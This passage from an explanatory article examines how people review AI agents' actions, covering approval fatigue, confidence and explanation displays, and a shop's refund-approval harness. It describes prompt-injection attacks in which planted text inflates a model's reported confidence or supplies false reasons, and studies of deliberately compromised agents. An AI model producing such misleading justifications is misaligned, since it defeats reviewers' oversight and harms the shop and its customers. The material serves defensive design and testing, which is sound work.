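Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Fatigue also can't be the whole problem, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

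Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the post announcing that the product would be the default. It recorded the testers' decisions, but the post doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clearly dangerous they were. The choice of commands also affects the classifier's score. On ambiguous requests designed by Ji and colleagues, auto mode allowed 81 percent of the unauthorised actions.

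The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose and may not have known which folders or servers mattered. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It is hard to say which effect was stronger. To match the classifier, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. The classifier would therefore probably still do better on commands like these in a fairer test, though perhaps by much less.

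Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating each for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These users were doing their own work, but they had also chosen their mode, and developers who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

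Neither comparison shows how well a careful reviewer can judge actions. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that users check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reported in a March post that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and in an August post that they accepted 97 percent. The company doesn't explain the increase or say whether it measured both figures the same way. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have become less attentive.

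A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them, only one point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. The experiment is better evidence because Anthropic knew which command was bad. Users' settings are also better evidence than the approval rate. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

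The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than prompts, which is plausible. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, whereas prompts interrupt the work dozens of times. A plan also describes the whole task in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A prompt may instead show a long shell command, and many users can't easily tell what it will do.

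However, a rejection means something different in each case. A user can reject a plan because it is incomplete or because they have changed their mind, and the agent then writes a better one. A plan may also contain more to object to than a command that runs the tests. Nobody checked whether the rejected plans were bad or the accepted ones good, so the 39 percent figure doesn't show that people judge plans well.

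Interviews with developers fit the view that attention depends on perceived risk and effort. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watched an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. They also cared whether an action matched what they wanted, which a plan shows more directly than a single command.

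*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises other studies in which developers made spot checks instead of full reviews and paid less attention as a task went on. The evidence on attention comes from only four engineers. The evidence on spot checks comes from interviews with 17 developers, probably those in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards.

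### Fewer prompts did not bring better decisions

If fatigue were the main cause of bad approvals, people would decide better when they saw fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a test with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands, with no attacker involved. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the user's goals. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

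People in one group approved each action themselves. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. People in the third group first wrote four rules, for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
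| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts for excessive actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The second group's setup resembles a classifier followed by human review. The model had let through eight actions, all of them necessary, and referred all seven excessive ones to people, who still approved nearly half of them. The prompts described each action in the same words as in the other groups and didn't recommend a decision, so the result doesn't show how people respond to an explicit warning.

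The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes. Part of the high approval rate is a selection effect, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which left more permissive people to answer them. But this group blocked the fewest excessive actions overall, even counting those blocked by "never" rules. People may feel safer once they have set rules, though Yan didn't test this. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group later.

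Some of the approvals were probably sensible. In the first group, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Only 21 percent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both actions as excessive because the task required neither, so the approval rate overstates how often people made a mistake.

Even so, these participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. The participants read short descriptions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse, while Anthropic's testers had one bad command in a whole session. People probably search less carefully for something they rarely find, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that this caused the gap.

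### What a displayed confidence does

Before AI agents were common, researchers studied how confidence values affect people's decisions. Their main concern was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A good confidence value should reduce this bias by helping people decide when to check.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions and, after each one, chose whether to keep it or use the AI model's. Some saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as "8 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these values were well calibrated.

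People who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when the confidence was above 80 percent, and seemed to rely on it less when the confidence was below 60 percent. Those who didn't see the confidence relied on the model about equally at every level. Showing the confidence therefore changed people's reliance in the right direction, but it didn't make their final decisions more accurate. People were right 65 percent of the time on their own, and the model was right 75 percent of the time. The cases where the model's confidence was low were also hard for people, so knowing not to trust the model didn't help them find the right answer.

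Shop staff would have the same difficulty judging a refund for a damaged kettle. A low confidence value might lead them to doubt the refund, but they would still need a photo or the kettle itself to decide. The benefit also depends on the value being reported honestly. If people rely on a model more when its confidence is high, an attacker can exploit this by raising the value.

None of the participants in that experiment saw a false confidence value. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the effect of one in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using words instead of numbers. In their second experiment, 179 people read a language model's answers to test questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers had the model begin its explanation by stating that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and spread these versions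 evenly over the questions regardless of the model's real confidence.

With all three models tested, people were most confident when the model's answer was worded as certain and least confident when it was worded as uncertain. This stated certainty carried no information about the answer, much like a confidence value that an attacker controls, although no attacker was involved. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's token probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But participants who also answered the questions themselves still didn't get more of them right.

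Overstated confidence can improve decisions when the AI is better than the person and the person trusts it too little. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. An attacker who raises confidence specifically on the wrong decisions removes that benefit. The paper also describes a study in which confidence values affected trust much less than the model's accuracy did, so people may not always pay attention to those values.

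### What an explanation does

Explanations persuade people more reliably than they inform them. In the same experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. For one of the models, the median length was 115 words for the long version, 34 for the short version, and 9 for the version with no reasons. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons, and most confident in answers with long explanations.

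The extra text didn't help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing. In the first experiment, where people read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUROC was about 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. Most participants were not experts on the questions, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old. But a reviewer can be just as unable to check a claim such as "Item arrived damaged".

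*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) measured decisions instead of estimates, with about 100 people in each condition. They judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time without an explanation and 88 percent with an explanation of the recommended answer. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

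This average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong, possibly because people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there and became more cautious.

The logic questions come closest to an approval prompt that gives a false reason. No automatic method could produce good explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every answer choice, including the wrong ones. So when the AI picked a wrong answer, people read a competent argument for it. The AI's mistake was not deliberate, but the argument worked much like a justification that a hijacked model might invent.

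Zhang and colleagues found no such effect when they explained each income prediction with a chart of the factors behind it. The charts did not lead people to rely on the model more or to be more selective about when they relied on it. But only nine people saw the charts, too few to rule out an effect. Charts are also less persuasive than arguments in words.

### Confidence in missed errors

A clearer display of an agent's work can make people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company checked answers that an agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong because of the agent's own mistakes. Each person checked four answers with a standard display and four with a new one. The standard display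 listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one also listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had marked as met.

| | Standard display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

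The counts follow from the researchers' published averages. People missed as many errors with the new display but were more confident when they missed them. Hedges' g, which divides a difference in averages by the spread of the data, was 0.18 for accuracy (small at most) and 0.85 for confidence when missing errors (large). The size of the confidence effect is very uncertain because the study had so few participants, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

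The ticks may have contributed, because the display showed one whenever the agent judged that it had met a requirement, even if that judgment was wrong. Each tick was in effect a confidence value written by the model, but it looked like the result of a check. Several participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed reasonable, even though it had carried out one of the steps incorrectly.

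In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding the defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never ran the particular check that would have revealed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their activity and confidence were therefore poor indicators of how well they were doing.

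### People working with hijacked agents

All these results on confidence and explanations come from honest mistakes or from text that the researchers assigned. An attacker can try to remove the visible signs of trouble that may accompany an honest mistake. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants a deliberately compromised agent to use in realistic tasks, such as choosing a job applicant, planning a trip or answering email. In the trip task, the agent raised a competitor's price and then gave a well-reasoned recommendation based on it.

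Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among participants who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6 percent answered yes or said they were unsure, and 2.7 percent could say what the attack was. With an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output, 25 percent noticed something. The benefit depended on how easy the output was to check:

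| Task | Noticed something, notice only | Noticed something, interrupting alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the web for an answer | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Plan a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answer email | 9.3% | 15% |

The exact rates should be treated with caution. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results tables have 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, each alert figure above is based on about 20 people. Every participant faced attacks, so we also can't tell how many would have reported something odd about an ordinary agent. The study measured what people noticed, not whether they would have refused to approve an action.

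Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems with AI was a poor guide to whether they noticed the attacks. Confident participants noticed 8.0 percent of them, and less confident participants noticed 8.9 percent. Technical experts did slightly worse than others (6.8 against 9.6 percent with only the opening notice), but that gap amounts to a handful of people. People who saw the alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agents more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

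Li and colleagues varied the warnings but not the agents' reasons, so their results don't show how much a false explanation adds to an attack. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were also malicious. Volunteers approved far fewer of these malicious requests when they saw the linked history than when they read only a short description.

In that study, better information improved people's decisions and made their confidence a better match for whether they were right. Hossain and colleagues measured this match with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right (lower is better). It fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the linked history. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, confidence rose but accuracy did not, possibly because their display repeated the agent's own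 beliefs, while the one in Hossain and colleagues' study showed facts that a trusted monitor would record. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

Although the linked history improved people's judgments, it raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7 to 85.8 percent. The shop's staff review 50 of every 100 refunds, which would take them about 28 minutes instead of 14. If injected text lengthened the queue to 71, the reviews would take 39 minutes. Staff who still had only 14 minutes would have to skim, even with a better screen.

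## What should a reviewer be shown?

Staff who have 14 minutes for 50 refunds can spend about 17 seconds on each. The shop can choose what they see in that time. The simplest approval screen prints the tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) similarly recommends, but does not require, that a client show the user a tool's inputs before the call and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Model Context Protocol (2024) made the same recommendation.

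The protocol's only stated purpose for showing inputs is to prevent data leaks. If an agent puts a password into a web search, the user can see it. In the refund call, however, two of the four inputs are the model's claims about the other two. A screen that shows `amount`, `confidence` and `reason` in the same style follows the protocol's advice and displays the true amount, but staff may still read "Item arrived damaged" as something the shop has established.

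### Hide, label or delay

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, lists misplaced trust in agents among its ten main risks for agentic AI. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, report that confident, polished explanations misled people into approving harmful actions. They name incidents for several other risks, but none for this one. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts and practitioners worked on the list, so its advice is best read as expert opinion.

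A developer can treat the model's confidence and reason in three ways:

| Policy | Benefit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide them | Planted text can't reach staff through these fields | Staff lose clues that sometimes reveal an attack, and the explanation for unusual but proper refunds |
| Show them, labelled as the model's unverified claim | Staff keep the clues and know who wrote them | A false reason may persuade people despite the label |
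| Show them only after a first judgment | The model's claims can't influence the first judgment | Reviews take longer, and staff may click anything to get to the reason |

The best evidence for hiding explanations from reviewers comes from tests in which Kodathala and colleagues used programs as approvers. When a program believed every explanation, an accurate card helped only after the researchers removed the explanation. Few people are that gullible, but Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right from wrong. One reason to show reviewers a model's text is that it can contain hints that the model was hijacked, as one letter in Wirth's hiring experiment did.

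The evidence for labelling is thinner. The card that Kodathala and colleagues designed labels the agent's explanation as untrusted, and language models acting as approvers refused nearly all attacks when they saw it. But the card also showed the real action, which probably mattered more than the label. Weng also proposes showing the agent's account only as clearly labelled, untrusted text, but didn't test this on people. Some evidence suggests that leaving the label off does harm. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one display showed the agent's own judgments as ticks, and people who missed an error were more confident when they used it.

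Delay is meant to prevent anchoring, where the first thing people read limits what they look for afterwards. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* describes this in code review, where reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for and miss the agent's edits to other files. In the closest experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, people made their own prediction before deciding whether to use the model's. Everyone predicted first, so the experiment can't show whether the order helped. Delay also adds about four minutes to 50 reviews if opening and reading the reason takes five seconds each time.

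Staff can do very little with a reported confidence of 0.96, because the harness can check only that the number is in range. A reason, however, may contain a claim that someone can check. The shop could therefore hide the confidence and show the reason, with a label, after staff have made a first judgment. This suggestion is based on indirect evidence, and a team with a long queue might reasonably settle for the label alone.

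The harness can let staff hold a refund at once if the reason makes them suspicious, but require other evidence, such as a photo, if it makes them want to pay more than they chose before reading it. A planted reason can then delay a refund, but can't by itself raise the payment.

OWASP's guidelines don't settle what a reviewer should be shown. Velida quotes nine of them in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*. One specifies a plain-language summary of the risk and excludes "model-generated rationales". Another recommends cues such as "low certainty" or "unverified source". A harness can produce an "unverified source" cue from its provenance labels. But if it bases the "low certainty" cue on the model's reported confidence, planted text that raises that confidence also removes the cue.

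### The card for the kettle refund

The card on the left prints the call. The harness builds the card on the right from the call, the shop's records and its own log.

```
NAIVE CARD                     CARD BUILT BY THE HARNESS

Refund request                 PAY $60.00
Order: K-1187                  to the card that paid for order K-1187
Amount: $60
Reason: Item arrived damaged   FROM THE SHOP'S RECORDS
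Confidence: 96%                Order total:      $60.00
                               Delivery:         2 days late
[Approve]   [Reject]           Policy:           $5 if late, $60 if damaged
                               Proof of damage:  none on file

                               READ BEFORE THIS CALL
                               1 message from the customer
                               Text sent to the model:  610 characters
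                               Text in the staff view:  140 characters
                               [Open everything the model received]

                               YOUR FIRST CHOICE
                               [Pay $5] [Ask for a photo] [Reject] [Pay $60]

                               MODEL'S CLAIM, NOT CHECKED
                               (opens after your first choice)
                               | Item arrived damaged
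```

Every value on the naive card matches the call, and a damaged kettle would justify a full refund, so an employee has no reason to hesitate. They would miss that the delivery was late, that lateness is worth only $5, and that nobody has provided proof of damage. They also wouldn't know that the model received 470 characters missing from the staff view. The card also doesn't show that the model wrote both the reason and the confidence.

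The card shows character counts because a general warning would be useless at this shop. Every refund starts with a customer's message, so "The model has read untrusted content" would appear on every card, and staff would soon ignore it. The counts differ only when the model received something that staff can't see. This will sometimes happen with honest messages too, for example if the staff view collapses earlier emails. The counts also can't flag planted text that is visible to staff, so staff still have to read the message. A coding agent's card can use a simpler warning if many of its tasks involve no outside content.

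"Approve" and "Reject" are too few options when the records don't contain enough information to decide the case. An employee who doubts the damage can ask for a photo instead of guessing. If they choose "Pay $5", the harness writes a new call with the amount from the policy file, so the agent can't fill in the fields again.

The claim comes last so that it can't push the amount off the screen. The harness cuts the claim at, say, 120 characters, marks the cut and keeps the full text in the log. It also displays the claim as plain text, with no working links or images. OWASP warns that an image tag pointing to an outside address can leak parts of a conversation when the screen loads the image. It also advises developers to flag characters that are invisible or that reverse the reading direction. The customer's message and any delivery note a customer typed need the same treatment.

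Developers should write the headings and warnings in advance so that the model can't reword them. Velida does this in an agent that answers questions about personal health data. A fixed banner tells users that the answers aren't medical advice, and users can't close it. However, people may stop noticing a banner that never changes.

The facts have the most evidence behind them of any part of the card. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they saw where the data came from and which restriction applied than when they saw only the exact arguments, which is roughly what the naive card shows. The study didn't test the order of the parts, the character counts, the extra buttons or the delayed claim, so those choices are based on judgment.

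### Which refunds reach a person

The shop also has to replace the gate that paid any refund with a reported confidence of 0.9 or more. OWASP's *1. General controls* mentions tiers of oversight and a list of actions that an AI system may not take on its own. The shop can sort refunds into such tiers with four checks that use neither the confidence nor the reason.

| Factor | What the harness checks | Rule at the shop |
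| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | Whether the money goes back to the customer who paid | The agent may never pay anyone else |
| Amount | The account's refunds this month, including this one | Above $100, ask staff |
| Provenance | Whether the shop's records alone justify the amount | If it depends on the customer's word, ask staff |
| Reversibility | Whether the shop can take the payment back | Small damage claims can get store credit without review |

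A $5 refund for a late delivery needs no review, because the carrier's dates and the policy file justify it. The $60 for the kettle depends on the customer's word, so staff review it whatever the model reports. The monthly total stops someone from splitting one large claim into many small ones.

The shop can estimate where "small" ends. Let *p* be the share of damage claims that are false, *d* the share of false claims that staff catch, *A* the amount and *c* the cost of one review. A review saves money on average if

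*p* × *d* × *A* > *c*, or *A* > *c* / (*p* × *d*)

A review of 33 seconds by someone who earns $20 an hour costs about $0.18. If 4 percent of damage claims are false and staff catch 60 percent of them, review is worthwhile for claims above $0.18 / (0.04 × 0.6), or about $8. The formula leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing honest customers, which would raise the limit. It also assumes that the share of false claims stays the same. Once people learn that claims under $8 go through without review, false claims just below that amount may become more common, and the shop would have to recalculate. The formula doesn't work for harm that money can't repair, such as leaked customer data.

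For a coding agent, provenance can mean where a file came from. Weng's prototype tracks this during a session. If the agent downloads a file and then runs it, the user gets a prompt about running code from the network. If the mediator observes the agent writing a script, it checks the script when the agent saves it and doesn't prompt the user again when the agent runs it. However, the prototype trusts the output of a local build without tracing all the outside code that went into it.

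The harness can also record the order of tool calls itself, as another signal. One guideline that Velida quotes recommends an alert when an agent skips a usual check or combines tools in a new way. For the health agent, the clearest case would be an answer full of specific figures without any tool call. At the shop, it would be a refund for an order that the agent never looked up.

A low reported confidence could still add a refund to the review queue, which is safer than letting a high confidence remove it. But planted text could then fill the queue by lowering the reported confidence, so ignoring that value is simpler.

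Staff should also see a random sample of the refunds that the rules pay automatically, or nobody will notice what the rules miss. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day this way and ten are bad. A daily 5 percent sample has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one bad refund, rising to about 92 percent over five days. The sample would reveal a common problem within a week, but could easily miss a single large fraud.

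### What to log

Months later, someone may ask why the shop paid $60 for a late kettle. They should be able to find the answer in the log without relying on anyone's memory or the model's own explanation.

| Question | Record |
| --- | --- |
| What did the harness run? | The exact call, its hash and the payment provider's reply |
| What could have influenced the model? | Every text it received, in order, with the source and provenance label |
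| Which versions were in use? | The model, its instructions, the policy file and the routing rules |
| Why did staff see it, or not? | The result of each routing check |
| What did the employee see? | The card as displayed, and which parts they opened |
| What did they decide? | Who decided, the first and final choice, and the time of each |

Several sources recommend parts of this list. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to log tool use for audits. OWASP's *2. Input threats* suggests logging timestamps, session identifiers, the tool's name, and either its arguments or hashes of them. For code, OWASP recommends recording which developer approved a change and which AI tool and model version produced it. These lists don't include the displayed card, but without it an investigator can't tell whether an employee ignored a warning or never saw it.

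A hash saves space and protects privacy, but it can only confirm that a saved text hasn't changed. If the shop keeps only the hash of the customer's message, nobody can find the planted text later. Keeping full messages means storing personal data, so the shop needs a deletion date and strict limits on access.

Velida acknowledges that the health agent's log records which tools the agent called but not the arguments, and that administrators can edit it. Velida suggests storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The agent should be able to write to the log only through the harness. Entries the model wrote also have to keep the label "written by the model", or an investigator may later read "Item arrived damaged" as something the shop found out.

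A log can also make a careless review look thorough. tianpan.co's *Approval Fatigue* (2026), a blog post on approval steps, warns of a log that "falsely certifies a human looked", and lists approval times that are all close to zero as a warning sign. If the shop's staff approve most cards in two seconds, whatever the amount, they probably aren't reading them, though longer times wouldn't prove that they are.

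### Tests the shop can run

The shop can test whether the model's claims affect its decisions by changing only the claims. For the routing rules, it replays last month's calls with random values in `confidence` and `reason`. Every refund should take the same route as before. Any difference means one of the fields still affects routing.

If the shop uses an automated reviewer, it should first run each case twice without changes, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose 3 percent of verdicts differ between those two runs, and 11 percent differ when one run includes a more persuasive reason. The estimated effect of the more persuasive reason is 8 percentage points.

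People would remember a refund they had already seen, so the test for staff needs two versions of each card. One gives a neutral reason and the other a convincing false one, and each employee gets one version at random. The measure is

effect of the reason = share of bad refunds approved with the false reason − share approved with the neutral reason

If staff approve 45 of 100 bad refunds with the false reason and 30 of 100 with the neutral one, the effect is 15 points. The 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 28, so the test would show the direction of the effect but little about its size. With 400 refunds of each kind, the same rates would give an interval from about 8 to 22. Both intervals assume independent decisions, so they are probably too narrow if only three or four employees take part. The test should also include honest refunds. If staff reject many more of them when the card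 hides the reason, hiding it has a drawback that testing only bad refunds would miss.

A second test measures how many bad refunds the whole process stops:

share stopped = share of bad refunds sent to staff × share of those that staff reject

Suppose the routing rules send staff 90 percent of the bad test refunds and 30 percent of ordinary ones, and staff reject 60 percent of the bad ones they see. The process then stops 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, of the bad refunds. That figure holds only if staff review 30 percent of ordinary refunds. If they have time for just 15 percent, the shop must narrow its rules and measure again what share of bad refunds reaches staff.

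The 60 percent also depends on how rare bad refunds are in the queue. Yan's participants, who often met excessive actions, did far better than Anthropic's testers, who each met one dangerous command in a session. The studies differ in other ways, but a test in which half the cards are bad would probably overstate how well staff catch bad refunds. If about one real card in 50 is bad, the shop should mix in test cards at a similar rate. Staff would have to review 5,000 cards to collect decisions on 100 bad ones, which would take ten days at 500 a day. The harness must block payment on the test cards whatever staff click.

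Both tests need refunds with planted requests, including some that claim certainty, because those were the ones that defeated the confidence gates Yao and colleagues tested. The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the card or the rules.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

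tianpan.co quotes this passage but describes it as a duty of deployers, the organisations that use a system. Article 14 is mainly about how providers design and supply the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that builds an agent and also uses it would have both sets of duties.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU has moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The listed uses include sorting job applicants but not handling refunds for kettles, so a hiring system like the one in Wirth's experiment would probably count as high-risk.

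Article 14 doesn't prescribe an approval card or specify whether to show a model's reasons. Making staff aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it. In Li and colleagues' study, people who were confident they could spot problems with AI noticed no more attacks than the others. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists "Automation does not influence human judgment" among mistaken assumptions about oversight. A provider or deployer could test that assumption on its own system by swapping the model's reasons and counting how often reviewers approve.
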